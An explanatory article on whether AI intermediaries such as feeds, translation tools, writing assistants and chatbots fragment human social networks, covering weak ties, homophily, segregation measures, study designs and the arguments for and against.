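# Do AI intermediaries fragment human social networks?

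## Social ties and the AI systems that come between people

An AI intermediary is an artificial intelligence system that selects, translates, drafts or answers messages that people would otherwise exchange directly, or that takes the place of one of those people. Examples include news feeds, machine translation, writing assistants and chatbots. Sociologists and computer scientists have begun to ask whether these systems fragment social networks, the webs of relationships among people. Fragmentation can mean that people have fewer relationships, that their relationships stay within their own group, or that a network splits into unconnected parts.

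A person can use several such systems in an ordinary day. A bookkeeper at a freight company in Antwerp opens Instagram at breakfast, and a ranking algorithm picks whose news she sees. Most of it will not come from friends. A US court found in an antitrust case against Meta that Americans spend 17% of their time on Facebook, and 7% on Instagram, viewing friends' content, as SpaceDaily reported in November 2025. The court added that users now tend to share what they find by private message, so the figures don't measure how much contact people have (ruling excerpted by Tech Policy Press in *Key excerpts Meta wins bout with FTC over Instagram WhatsApp deals*). At ten, a translation tool turns a Polish driver's message into Dutch. After lunch, an assistant drafts her reply to a cousin's wedding invitation, and she sends it after changing one word. At four, she asks a chatbot how to book a customs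 refund, a question she used to take to a colleague in another department. A workplace report covered by Hale (2026) in *Report warns employees are increasingly asking AI questions they previously have asked* describes the same habit.

### Kinds of tie

A tie is a relationship between two people who have repeated contact. The bookkeeper has a tie with the colleague, and with the driver if he writes most weeks, but not with the man who once sold her a bicycle. Researchers can seldom observe ties directly, so they count proxies such as phone calls, survey answers or entries in a population register. A result that holds for phone calls may not hold for register entries.

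A weak tie is one with little contact, little closeness or few friends in common. A cross-group tie joins people who differ on a named attribute such as language, party, class or ethnicity. A tie can be one without being the other. A person may share a language, class and religion with a cousin she sees only at weddings, so their tie is weak but not cross-group. A marriage between a Dutch speaker and a French speaker is a very strong cross-group tie.

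In *Segregation in Social Networks Based on Acquaintanceship and Trust*, DiPrete, Gelman and colleagues (2011) used the 2006 General Social Survey to compare the people Americans trust with the much larger group they know. Acquaintances were about as segregated as close ties by race, politics, religiosity and social standing, as respondents perceived them. Family networks were less segregated on several dimensions than those from workplaces, neighbourhoods or voluntary associations. A technology that eroded only weak ties would therefore not necessarily make people's social circles more uniform.

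A bridge is a tie, or a person, linking parts of a network that would otherwise be far apart or unconnected. Whether a tie is a bridge depends on the rest of the network, not just on the two people it connects. If news passes between the Antwerp office and a haulage firm in Łódź only through the bookkeeper and the driver, their tie is a bridge. If thirty of her colleagues also deal with that firm, the tie still crosses a language border but is hardly a bridge.

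Homophily is the tendency of similar people to form and keep ties. *Birds of a Feather* (McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Cook, 2001) reviewed evidence of it in relationships ranging from marriage to appearing together in public, and separated two sources. Baseline homophily comes from who is available. In an office where everyone speaks Dutch, for example, every office friendship joins two Dutch speakers, whatever anyone prefers. Inbreeding homophily is any similarity beyond that baseline. The combined effect is large for race in the United States. Only 8% of adults who named at least two people with whom they discussed important matters named anyone of another race, less than a seventh of what random choice would give. Ties between dissimilar people also dissolve faster, so maintaining the same number of cross-group ties takes more upkeep.

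Triadic closure is the tendency of two people with a common friend to form a tie, as when two of the bookkeeper's friends meet at her birthday party and start seeing each other without her. Researchers disagree about whether closure makes segregation worse. According to *Cumulative effects of triadic closure and homophily in social networks* (2018), it does, because people choose similar friends and then meet more similar people through them, in a self-reinforcing cycle. *On the Effect of Triadic Closure on Network Segregation* (2022) finds that closure reduces segregation in several standard models of network growth, with support from a large citation network. Closure can have this effect because it can introduce people to friends of friends who differ from them and whom they would not have chosen on their own.

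### Why bridges tend to be weak

The best-known argument about which ties hold a society together comes from the sociologist Mark Granovetter. *The Strength of Weak Ties* (Granovetter, 1973) defines the strength of a tie as a combination of time spent together, emotional intensity, mutual confiding and exchanged favours. Granovetter then uses triadic closure, the tendency of two people with strong ties to the same person to know each other, to argue that bridges, the ties that provide the only path between two groups, are weak.

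Suppose Ann has strong ties to both Ben and Carla. Ben and Carla will probably meet, because each spends so much time with Ann. If Ann is with Ben 60% of the time and with Carla 40%, and the two are independent, all three are together 24% of the time. Ben and Carla are also likely to get on, since each resembles Ann, and if they didn't, both would feel the strain of disliking a good friend's friend. It should therefore be rare for two people to have strong ties to the same person but no tie to each other. Granovetter deliberately exaggerated this by assuming that it never happens.

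In the strictest sense, a bridge is a tie that provides the only path between two people. Suppose Ann and Ben have a strong tie. If Ann has another strong tie, say to Carla, then Carla and Ben must know each other, and a second path runs from Ann through Carla to Ben, so the tie between Ann and Ben is not a bridge. A strong tie could be a bridge only if neither person had another strong tie, which is unlikely in a network of any size. Bridges are therefore almost always weak ties, though many weak ties are not bridges.

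Because a tie is rarely the only path between two people in a large population, Granovetter extended the reasoning to local bridges. A tie is a local bridge of degree *n* if the next-shortest path between the two people has *n* steps, with *n* greater than two. Losing a local bridge of degree 13 lengthens the path between them far more than losing one of degree 3.

Granovetter's 1973 paper had thin evidence, and Watts's *Weak Ties and the Origins of Network Science* describes it as almost entirely qualitative. Its best-known numbers come from 54 professional, technical and managerial workers in a Boston suburb who had found a job through a contact. Only 16.7% had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, while 55.6% had seen them less often than that but more than once a year, and 27.8% once a year or less. Most of anyone's ties are weak, so weak ties would dominate even if strength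 made no difference. Granovetter raised this objection in a footnote but left it open because he lacked data on how many acquaintances people have. A smaller result concerns ties that are both weak and cross-group. In an experiment, white participants had to pass a booklet along a chain of personal contacts to a Black stranger. Half the chains arrived when the first white-to-Black handover went to an "acquaintance", compared with 26% when it went to a "friend".

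A test on the scale of a society had to wait for phone records. Onnela, Saramäki and colleagues, in *Structure and tie strengths in mobile communication networks*, took 18 weeks of mobile calls covering about a fifth of one country's population. They counted a tie wherever two people had each called the other at least once, and measured its strength by total talking time. That gave 4.6 million people and 7.0 million ties. For each tie they computed the overlap between the two people's contacts,

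$$O = \frac{s}{a + b - 2 - s}$$

where $s$ counts the contacts they share, and $a$ and $b$ count all the contacts that each of them has. Two people with ten contacts apiece, each other included, who share three have an overlap of 3/15, or 0.2. Overlap rose with talking time for about 95% of ties, as Granovetter had predicted.

Onnela and colleagues then deleted ties from the data in order of strength. When they deleted the weakest first, the network held until about 80% of its ties were gone, then abruptly fell apart. When they deleted the strongest first, it shrank gradually without a breaking point. Deleting the ties with the least overlap first broke it sooner, at about 60%. These tests measure only whether the network stays connected. The records contain nothing on language, class or party, so they cannot show whether the ties holding it together crossed groups. The deleted ties also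 could not grow back, as some would in life. Since the network broke only after losing so many ties, a modest loss of weak ties would leave most people connected, though often by longer routes. In simulations on the same network, most people first heard a piece of news through a tie of intermediate strength, because people joined by weak ties talked too little to pass much on.

Evidence from other networks is more mixed. *Networks of strong ties* examines two online networks, including BuddyZoo, where a tie means that two users list each other as buddies. It counts a tie as weak when the two users share no other contact. Removing all the weak ties cut off some users and lengthened the paths among the rest, but had no dramatic effect on either network. *The anatomy of a population-scale social network* (Bokányi, Heemskerk and Takes, 2022) uses official registers to map all 17.2 million residents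 of the Netherlands. A link in that network records kinship, a shared household, school or workplace, or living next door, and does not show whether the two people ever speak. Of 827 million links, only 9,419 joined people who would otherwise be at least six steps apart, and 92% of those were family or household links. The longest bridges were therefore mostly of a kind people think of as strong, but there were too few of them to matter much to the network as a whole. Through family and household links alone, two random residents were 9.66 steps apart on average. Adding links between next-door neighbours reduced the average to 6.12, and adding those from schools and workplaces reduced it to 4.64.

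That suggests that where a tie comes from matters, as well as how strong it is. Granovetter guessed this when he discussed Boston's West End, a neighbourhood of close families that failed to organise against its own demolition. Its residents made new acquaintances mainly through existing friends, and a tie formed that way cannot be a bridge. Weak ties can bridge only if people have several separate settings in which to form them. Granovetter called this speculation because he lacked network data. *Multiplexity is temporal* (2024) used the timing of phone calls to infer how many social settings a tie spans. Ties confined to one setting bridged more than ties that spanned several. This was true at every level of contact, even among pairs with five contacts or fewer.

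People do not necessarily place a high value on the ties that indirectly connect others. In *Measuring Social Media Network Effects*, Aral, Benzell and colleagues (2026) asked 10,528 American social media users to rank eight of their connections, the four closest and four others, by value. On Facebook and Instagram, stronger ties ranked higher. Someone who loses touch with an acquaintance may therefore think they have lost little, even though other people lose an indirect connection they did not know they had.

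### What the systems do to a tie

The standard term for AI in personal communication is AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define it as communication between people in which a computational agent works on behalf of one of them by "modifying, augmenting, or generating messages" to achieve a communicative or interpersonal goal. They describe these systems by features such as how much the AI changes a message, how far it acts without supervision, and whether it serves the sender or the receiver.

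The definition deliberately excludes feeds, email filters and friend suggestions, because including every algorithm that supports communication would make the field unmanageable. It also excludes assistants such as Siri, because they don't represent anyone. These exclusions make sense for a study of messages, but they leave out the systems that most directly influence who meets whom. The research that followed has a similar gap. As *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) notes, this research mostly examines partners who have already been put together, and leaves open who then goes on to interact with whom.

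It is more useful to group AI intermediaries by what they do to a given tie. Some select the partner, like the breakfast feed or a people recommender that suggests whom to befriend, follow or contact. Others transform the message, like a translation tool, but the bookkeeper and the driver still address each other. The assistant that answered the wedding invitation wrote on a person's behalf, and the cousin may never learn that. The chatbot at four o'clock took the partner's place, so the colleague received no message.

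An AI that writes for someone differs only in degree from one that replaces them. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a form of group deliberation in which a person sets out their views, an AI agent argues for them in their absence, and the person can later inspect and correct what the agent said. The person is still the author in a real sense, but whoever is on the other side has spent the time with a machine instead of with them.

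*Futuring Social Assemblages* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a different classification from earlier research, in which AI acts as mediator, social agent or community facilitator. The community facilitator category includes both matchmaking and forum moderation, which affect a network's structure very differently. Matchmaking creates ties, while moderation mostly governs how people behave within them.

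Some AI systems don't fit neatly into one of the four categories. A spam filter handles messages, but it also selects partners by blocking some senders. Most of the messages it blocks would never have led to a tie, but it could plausibly block a first email from a stranger abroad, which might have started a tie between otherwise separate groups. A summary of a group chat transforms messages on the receiver's side, but it also selects partners, because a member whose remarks it never includes has in effect dropped out of the conversation for anyone who reads only the summary.

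A chatbot that advises on a quarrel is harder still to classify, because it affects two ties and its role depends on which one is meant. If the bookkeeper falls out with her sister, asks a chatbot what to do and sends the apology it drafts, the system has written on her behalf in the tie with her sister. *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text* (2026) calls this sort of AI help between romantic partners "the covert triad" in its subtitle. But the bookkeeper might once have taken the quarrel to a friend, and in that tie the chatbot has taken the friend's place.

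AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, are more substitutes than intermediaries, because there is no other person at the end of the conversation. *Beyond the Hype* (2025) places them in a research tradition called human-machine communication, which treats the AI as the communicator rather than a channel to someone else. They are still relevant to fragmentation because social ties need repeated contact, which takes time. If people spend evenings with an AI companion instead of with friends, which researchers call displacement, those friendships can lapse even if no AI ever handled the friends' messages to each other. But the companion might equally replace television, in which case friendships need not suffer.

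The question about the customs refund is a less striking substitution, but it may matter more for bridges. The bookkeeper meets her colleague in the other department in only one setting, and mostly when she needs something. *Multiplexity is temporal* found that ties confined to one setting bridge most, and small requests may be all that keeps this tie going.

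## What fragmentation means and how to measure it

Suppose the bookkeeper in Antwerp stops asking her colleague in the other department about customs, and after a year the two no longer speak. Each has one fewer tie, which is tie loss. If the colleague was one of her few French-speaking contacts, a larger share of her remaining ties is now within her own language group. If this happens across a city, the result is segregation, in which ties fall within groups more often than they would under random mixing. If nobody else linked the two departments, the office network has split into parts with no path between them, which is disconnection. Tie loss often happens without the other two. Segregation and disconnection can also grow while everyone keeps the same number of ties, if people replace old ties with new ones of a different kind.

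Studies of AI often measure loneliness, which is a feeling. Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to have a personal conversation with a chatbot every day for four weeks, and found that they became lonelier than a control group. One of their measures was a three-item scale on how often people lack companionship, feel left out or feel isolated. The trial's *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026) distinguished this from "objective loneliness", which covered lunches and dinners eaten alone in the past week and meetings with friends or relatives from outside the household. The chatbot users also ate more dinners alone. But someone can eat alone more often for a month without losing any friends, so counting these dinners measures time with others rather than ties. It also doesn't show whether the people they would have eaten with belonged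 to their own group.

Polarization, by contrast, is the distance between people's opinions. Members of two parties can grow further apart in their views while still marrying and hiring each other, and people can sort themselves into like-minded groups without anyone changing their mind. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* reports a chat-room experiment in which segregation fell under one kind of AI assistance, although only 6.4% of all participants ever changed their stance.

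### Three measures and eight people

The simplest measure of tie loss is the mean number of ties per person. With $M$ ties among $N$ people it is

$$\bar{k} = \frac{2M}{N}$$

because each tie counts once for each of the two people it joins.

For segregation, the easiest measure to compute is the E-I index, short for external and internal. If $E$ is the number of cross-group ties and $I$ the number of within-group ties,

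$$\text{E-I} = \frac{E - I}{E + I}$$

It runs from −1, when every tie is within a group, to +1, when every tie crosses groups.

Assortativity compares the network with random mixing. The standard formula comes from Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*. For ordinary two-way ties it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i e_{ii} - \sum_i a_i^2}{1 - \sum_i a_i^2}$$

Here $e_{ii}$ is the share of all ties that join two members of group $i$. Every tie has two ends, and $a_i$ is the share of all tie ends that belong to members of group $i$. The numerator is the share of ties within groups minus the share expected if tie ends were paired at random. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could take. Random mixing gives 0, and a network with only within-group ties gives 1.

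In a network of four Dutch speakers and four French speakers, suppose everyone has ties with all the others in their own language group, which makes six ties within each group. Each Dutch speaker also has a tie with a different French speaker. The network then has 12 within-group ties and 4 cross-group ties, and the mean number of ties per person is 2 × 16/8, or 4. The E-I index is (4 − 12)/16, or −0.5. The within-group share of ties is 12/16, or 0.75. Each group has half the tie ends, so random pairing would give an expected within-group share of 0.5² + 0.5², or 0.5. Assortativity is therefore (0.75 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.5.

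| Network | Within-group ties | Cross-group ties | Mean ties | E-I index | Assortativity | Separate parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting network | 12 | 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Half of each kind lost, evenly across groups | 6 | 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Depends which ties go |
| Two cross-group ties lost | 12 | 2 | 3.5 | −0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
| All cross-group ties lost | 12 | 0 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
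| Two mixed circles | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0.33 | −0.33 | 2 |

Halving both kinds of tie leaves these people with half their social contacts but changes neither segregation measure. If they instead lose only two cross-group ties, the mean number of contacts per person falls only from 4 to 3.5, but assortativity rises from 0.5 to 0.71. Losing all four cross-group ties leaves no chain of contacts between the two language groups, so only 12 of the 28 possible pairs of people still have a path between them.

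The mixed circles contain the same eight people, rearranged so that each circle has two Dutch and two French speakers. Everyone in a circle has ties to everyone else in it, but no tie joins the two circles. Language segregation is lower than chance would produce, yet the network is disconnected. A people recommender that matched users by hobby and ignored language could push a network toward this pattern. In larger networks, where a complete split is rare, researchers usually measure disconnection by the share of people in the largest connected part. They often add the average number of steps between two people, because that distance can grow even while the network stays connected.

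### When the groups are unequal

Assortativity in the table equals the E-I index with its sign reversed. This is always true for two groups with equal shares of the tie ends, but not when the shares differ. In a large population that is 90% Dutch-speaking and 10% French-speaking, random mixing would put 82% of ties within groups (0.9² + 0.1²). The E-I index would be −0.64, which looks like heavy segregation, while assortativity would correctly be 0. Saxena, Kumar and Meena (2025), in *Homophily in Complex Networks*, say the index's main drawback is that it does not separate baseline homophily from any similarity beyond it.

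Newman's example is a survey of heterosexual partnerships in San Francisco in 1992, which sorted people into four racial and ethnic categories. About 74% of partnerships joined two people in the same category, compared with the 31% expected from random pairing, so assortativity was 0.62. The lowest possible assortativity depends on the number of groups. It is −1 with two equal groups but only −0.33 with four, because random mixing among four groups already produces mostly cross-group ties.

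Newman preferred this formula to an older one that gave misleading results when one group was much smaller than the rest. Saxena and colleagues argue that assortativity is also "severely biased" when groups differ in size, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose two people from the same group are three times as likely to have a tie as two people from different groups. With two equal groups, assortativity is 0.5. In the 90–10 population it is 0.21, even though the threefold difference is unchanged. A researcher comparing Antwerp with a city whose groups are closer in size could therefore mistake a difference in group sizes for a difference in behaviour.

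An odds ratio avoids this problem. It compares the odds of a tie between two people in the same group with the odds for two people in different groups, and would be about three in both populations as long as ties were sparse. According to Saxena and colleagues, people with no ties can distort it. For studies of AI, the size bias is less serious if researchers compare the same population before and after, or two populations formed by random assignment, but it is an obstacle to ranking countries or platforms by how segregated they are.

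Differences in activity can also distort measures of homophily. *Unveiling homophily beyond the pool of opportunities* (2024) examines Coleman's index, which scores each group's homophily separately, relative to what the group's size would predict. In artificial networks with the same built-in homophily for both groups, the index was too low for the minority and too high for the majority, and it changed when the minority became more or less active. A writing assistant that made one group more talkative could therefore change the index without changing whom anyone prefers to talk to.

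In very small networks, the baseline for random mixing has to account for the fact that people can't be their own partners. A Dutch speaker among the eight has three possible Dutch-speaking partners and four French-speaking ones, so a random choice stays within the group 3/7 of the time, not half. The version of Coleman's index in *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) uses this baseline, $(n-1)/(N-1)$ for a group of $n$ people in a population of $N$. With it, the starting network scores 0.56 instead of 0.5. The difference is negligible in a large population but not in a laboratory session with eight or nine participants.

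### Where the data come from

Most survey research on personal networks uses a name generator, a question that asks respondents to name people they have a particular kind of relationship with. *Personal networks and egocentric analysis* describes an early version that asked respondents to name the people who had influenced them. About a decade later, the sociologist Edward Laumann added a question about whether those people were connected to each other. Name generators cover contact through any channel, and a researcher can ask for each contact's language or political party. But respondents tend to forget weak ties and may have to guess a colleague's politics.

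If every respondent names the same number of connections, researchers can measure the cross-group share among those connections but not tie loss. Aral and colleagues, for example, had each respondent name eight connections and checked all 84,224 against the users' connection lists on the platforms. For Facebook, they also estimated the connections' race and gender from their names. Random errors in such estimates put some people in the wrong group and generally make a network look less segregated than it is.

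Name generators given to a scattered sample also can't show whether the whole network is disconnected, because the respondents' personal networks don't join up. Researchers can avoid this problem by interviewing everyone in a place. *Heterogeneous Endogenous Effects in Networks* (2019) uses surveys from Indian villages that asked people whose house they visit and who visits theirs, and whom they would ask for kerosene or rice and who would ask them. Both people should report each tie, so a mismatch reveals a forgotten or one-sided relationship.

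Interviewing everyone in a city is hardly possible. *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data* (2017) offers a cheaper method, in which researchers ask people how many of their contacts have certain traits and use a statistical model to infer the network's structure from the answers. Researchers could ask the bookkeeper how many people she talks to every week and how many of them speak French at home. Her answers would give her number of ties and her cross-group share without her naming anyone. Any conclusion about disconnection would depend on the statistical model.

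No established survey seems to let people name an AI in the same list as their human contacts; existing surveys ask about chatbots separately. Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) found that 36% of US users of AI companions felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool, and 20% said their companion was at times more reliable or supportive than friends or family. The polling firm YouGov interviewed 4,268 internet-using adults in May 2026 to find about 1,000 who used AI for emotional or social purposes, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'*. These answers measure attachment to AI but don't show whether the AI replaced anyone.

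If researchers repeated a survey that asked respondents to list people and AI systems together, they could see whether a chatbot had replaced, say, a sister on someone's list. But if the form had room for only five names, a respondent who added a chatbot might leave out a friend she still saw every week, and the survey would wrongly record a lost tie. Asking for AI systems on separate lines, after the same question about people, would avoid this.

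Daily diaries are better at catching brief encounters, because people fill them in while they still remember the day. The diaries usually record how many people someone met, or for how long, but not who they were. If the bookkeeper enters "five people" on Monday and again on Tuesday, she may have met five people twice or ten people once. Unless a diary identifies each person, it measures contact but doesn't show which contacts are ties.

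Message records identify both people and the time of every exchange, which allowed Onnela and colleagues to map millions of phone contacts. The records omit in-person meetings and messages on other apps, so when two people switch apps, it can look as if they have lost their tie. Researchers have also been able to treat a reply as evidence that someone spent time on it, but an AI assistant can now write the reply. If the bookkeeper stops reading the Polish driver's messages and an assistant answers them every week, the record looks the same as it did when the two were in touch.

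Platform graphs, the lists of who is linked to whom on a social network site, cover very large populations, and some include attributes such as location or employer. But a friend link usually remains after two people lose touch, so these graphs show how ties begin better than how they end. Researchers also depend on what companies release. Aral and colleagues could study connection lists on Facebook and post histories on X, but Instagram's restrictions kept them from gathering comparable data there.

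As the halved eight-person network roughly illustrates, a source that misses half of the within-group ties and half of the cross-group ties still gives the right E-I index and assortativity, but it halves the mean number of ties and may make a connected network look disconnected. A source that misses mostly cross-group ties distorts all of these measures.

### Adding AI, withdrawing it and randomizing communities

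Good data alone do not show what caused a change. People may turn to chatbots because they are already lonely, and people with many foreign contacts have more reason to use translation tools. Experiments address this problem by assigning AI use at random.

The French trial added AI use by randomly assigning half of its 12,365 participants to the daily chatbot conversations, according to *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Because assignment was random, the results are unlikely to be explained by who chose to use chatbots. But people who talk to a chatbot because researchers asked them to may react differently from people who sought one out. The control group continued as usual, which for some included using AI, so the trial compared more AI use with less, rather than with none.

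Withdrawal studies reverse this arrangement. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, had ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks and separately measured loneliness, the number of people they met and the time they spent socializing. Such studies will become more useful as people who have never used AI become scarce. But giving up AI does not necessarily undo the effects of having used it. If the bookkeeper loses her chatbot for two weeks, she may well call her colleague, but a friendship that lapsed two years ago will probably not resume in that time. A withdrawal study can therefore show that AI is displacing conversations now, yet fail to detect ties that have already ended because of it.

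A social media company can randomize its algorithm by giving some users a different feed or different friend suggestions. This is the most practical design for studying how ties form, because participants do not have to follow instructions or remember their contacts, and the platform can log everyone's new links. However, it usually captures only what happens on the platform, and users given a different feed still have friends who see the original one.

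Researchers can also randomize whole communities. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* did this on a small scale by giving everyone in a chat session the same kind of assistance. A much larger trial in Hyderabad introduced microfinance in 52 of 104 neighbourhoods. *Using Aggregated Relational Data to feasibly identify network structure without network data* explains that the researchers recorded how many links people had and how many of those links had a friend in common, but not who was linked to whom. They could therefore study tie loss but not how the wider network had changed. An AI trial that randomized towns and then asked only about loneliness would also miss the chance to measure changes in the wider network.

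### Why a trial can find half the effect

The main reason to assign whole communities to use AI is spillover, which occurs when one person's AI use affects people who were not assigned to use it. A tie joins two people, so if one of them stops calling, the other loses the tie as well.

Let $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the chance that a tie lapses within a year when neither, one or both of the people it joins use AI. In the simplest case each user adds the same small amount $d$, so $f_1 = f_0 + d$ and $f_2 = f_0 + 2d$. Now suppose researchers give AI to a random half of a town where nobody had it before, and all ties stay within the town. Whoever a person has ties with, each of those contacts has an even chance of having received AI. The average loss for people with AI is

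$$\tfrac{1}{2}f_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_2 = f_0 + 1.5d$$

and for people without it

$$\tfrac{1}{2}f_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}f_1 = f_0 + 0.5d$$

The trial finds a difference of $d$. If the whole town adopted AI, losses would rise from $f_0$ to $f_0 + 2d$, an increase twice as large as that difference. With a normal loss of 10% a year and a $d$ of 2 percentage points, the trial would show losses of 13% in the treated group and 11% in the control group, while universal adoption would raise losses from 10% to 14%. The trial understates the effect because the control group loses some ties when its friends use AI, and the treated group keeps some because half its friends have no AI.

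The result does not depend on each user adding the same amount. Subtracting one average from the other gives $(f_2 - f_0)/2$, and $f_1$ disappears. A trial that treats exactly half the town always finds half the effect of universal adoption, provided that a tie's survival depends only on the two people it joins. For any other share $p$ of people treated, the difference is

$$(1-p)(f_1 - f_0) + p(f_2 - f_1)$$

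Participants in a national trial are spread so thinly that $p$ is close to zero. The trial therefore measures $f_1 - f_0$, the effect of one person taking up AI while their friends carry on as before. That effect is a reasonable guide for advising an individual, but it can be a poor guide to the effect of everyone adopting AI, which could even have the opposite sign.

This has happened in at least one real setting. *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (2025) followed ties in Honduran villages, some of which received an education programme. In villages where the programme had a low dosage, financial ties between a treated and an untreated person were less likely to dissolve than ties in wholly untreated villages. But ties between treated people who had no other treated contacts had 73% higher odds of dissolving. Someone who looked only at the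 mixed ties would have concluded that the programme helped ties last.

Ties between untreated people with no treated contacts also had 16.5% higher odds of dissolving than ties in the untreated villages. The effect had spread beyond treated people's own ties, so even the formula with $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ was too simple for these villages. The programme did not involve AI, and its pattern may not recur, but it is a good reason not to simply double the effect measured in a trial of scattered individuals.

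Spillover can also make an effect look too large. If people with AI withdraw and their neglected friends see more of each other, the gap between the two groups widens and overstates the town's overall loss of ties.

Comparing treated towns with untreated ones recovers the full $2d$ if all ties stay inside the towns. In practice, some ties lead outside. If 30% of a treated town's ties go to people elsewhere who don't have AI, the measured effect shrinks to $1.7d$, because only one person in each of those ties uses AI. A bigger worry is that ties leading out of a town are the most likely to be bridges, and this design is least informative about them.

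### How many ties a study needs

Any effect of AI on segregation may be small. Suppose that 25% of people's ties cross a language line, as in the starting network of eight, and that AI reduces this to 23%. If people kept all their within-group ties, this would mean losing about one in ten cross-group ties. The E-I index would move only from −0.5 to −0.54.

A common standard is 80% power at the 5% level: an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real, and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference. A rule of thumb for comparing two shares gives the number of ties needed in each arm, meaning each of the groups under comparison:

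$$n \approx \frac{16\,s(1-s)}{\Delta^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.25 \times 0.75}{0.02^2} = 7{,}500$$

where $s$ is the starting share and $\Delta$ the change. The full formula gives about 7,150, so the shortcut is slightly cautious.

Both assume that ties are independent. Ties reported by the same person usually aren't, because somebody with one French-speaking friend is likely to have others. If each person reports $m$ ties and two ties of the same person have a correlation of $\rho$, the required number of ties grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. With ten ties each and a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 2.8, so the study needs 21,000 ties, or 2,100 people, per arm. Newman's formulas for the uncertainty of assortativity also assume independence, so they would overstate the precision of an estimate from such a survey.

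Some AI trials are already large enough. Fréget and colleagues planned to have 4,000 people per arm at the end of their trial, nearly twice the number required, so by asking each participant a few questions about ten contacts, they could have measured segregation as well as loneliness. The trial's length would have been a bigger problem, since few people lose a tenth of their cross-group ties in 28 days. A trial with only 300 people per arm could reliably detect a fall of about five percentage points but would usually miss smaller ones.

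Randomizing communities sharply increases the required sample size, because neighbours resemble each other. If each community has 100 people who each report ten ties, and the correlation between the ties of two different residents is just 0.02, the factor rises from 2.8 to 22.6 and the study needs about 170 communities per arm. If universal adoption doubles the effect, as in the simple spillover example, the study has to detect a fall of four points instead of two, and needs only a little over 40 communities per arm. Disconnection is even more demanding to study, because whether a path joins a community's language groups is a fact about the whole community. Each community therefore supplies a single observation, however many of its residents answer the survey.

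## The argument that AI intermediaries divide people, and the argument that they connect them

The same dispute arose over the internet. Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, showed that the outcome depends on how many people each person has time for and whether people prefer others like themselves. If everyone could keep up with everyone, wider access would end all separation. But a person who can choose among millions still talks to at most a few dozen a day, and someone who prefers similar people can now find enough of them to fill that time. In one example, twelve people of three types first form mixed local groups because each deals with whoever lives nearby. Once distance stops mattering, they regroup by type, and their separation rises from 0.35 to 1 on an index from 0 to 1. If they preferred variety, they could use the same freedom to mix more.

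### Five premises

The argument that AI intermediaries divide people needs five premises, though few authors state them all:

1. A growing share of contact passes through AI or ends with it.
2. This changes whom people contact, or how rewarding they find it.
3. Cross-group ties lose more than within-group ties, or gain less.
4. New ties do not make up the loss.
5. The changes in individual lives add up across the network.

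The first claim, that a growing share of people's dealings with each other goes through AI intermediaries, is the least controversial. The Antwerp bookkeeper, for example, had dealt with four by late afternoon. The claim would be wrong if message logs and diaries showed the share levelling off, or if the growth came only from things people never took to each other, such as questions they used to type into a search engine.

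Several authors defend the second premise by pointing to the habits people form when they use AI. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots, which are always available and demand little, change what people expect from interaction in general. In *Human–AI interactions reshape the self and our social networks* (2026), Teixeira, Shergill and Laban write that habits formed with language models spread to other people through conversation. Teixeira told Northeastern University that careless users may engage less with others and miss the friction that builds resilience. In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026), Denton, Davani and colleagues warn that people who keep handing their interpersonal problems to AI may lose the skills they need to maintain relationships.

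In the interviews for *Digital Companionship* (2025), users generally described chatbots as supplements to human relationships, and 14 of 15 users of the companion app Replika named a gap that it could fill and that people could not fill consistently. But people may be poor judges of whom they would otherwise have called. Better evidence that AI does not replace human contact would be a trial in which people randomly assigned to use AI kept contacting the same people as often as the control group did, and enjoyed it as much.

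The two sides disagree most about the third premise. Fisher (2025), in *The Paradox of Help in the AI Age*, argues that AI shrinks networks "from the outside in", because a good chatbot can feel more supportive than a distant acquaintance. *AI Individualism* (2025) similarly predicts that AI may partly substitute for weak ties, whereas the internet reduced the importance of strong ones. But weak ties are not necessarily cross-group ties, so people could lose their weak ties first, as Fisher argues, without becoming more segregated. A better reason to expect the greatest losses among cross-group ties is that they already tend to dissolve faster. The premise would be false if, where people used AI, cross-group ties survived or grew at least as well as within-group ties.

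The fourth premise would fail if researchers followed AI users for several years and found that they formed at least as many lasting ties as they lost, including ties across groups. Even then, a new tie might not serve the same purpose as the old one. For example, a correspondent in Seoul would not replace the bookkeeper's link to the other department. Fisher also worries that young people will never build the outer part of their networks, and a count of ties that ended would not include this loss.

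*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) supports the fifth premise by arguing that as more of people's relationships are with AI, they may become insulated from other people's influence. The effects on the network may appear only later and at a larger scale, a prediction that is hard to refute without a time frame. A reasonable test would compare whole towns with and without AI after several years. The premise would fail if residents' habits had changed in the towns with AI, but those towns were no more segregated and no less connected than the others. This could happen if neglected friends turned to each other. Benefits to individuals may not extend to the network either, since *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* found that better individual communication does not necessarily make networks less segregated.

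### Costs that AI could remove

People who argue that AI intermediaries connect people can accept that AI changes whom people contact and that the changes add up, but they deny that ties between groups fare worse than ties within groups. Contact across groups is harder because people may lack a common language, fear saying the wrong thing or not know whom to approach. Two Dutch-speaking colleagues in the same office face few of these obstacles. An AI system that removes them should therefore help cross-group ties most.

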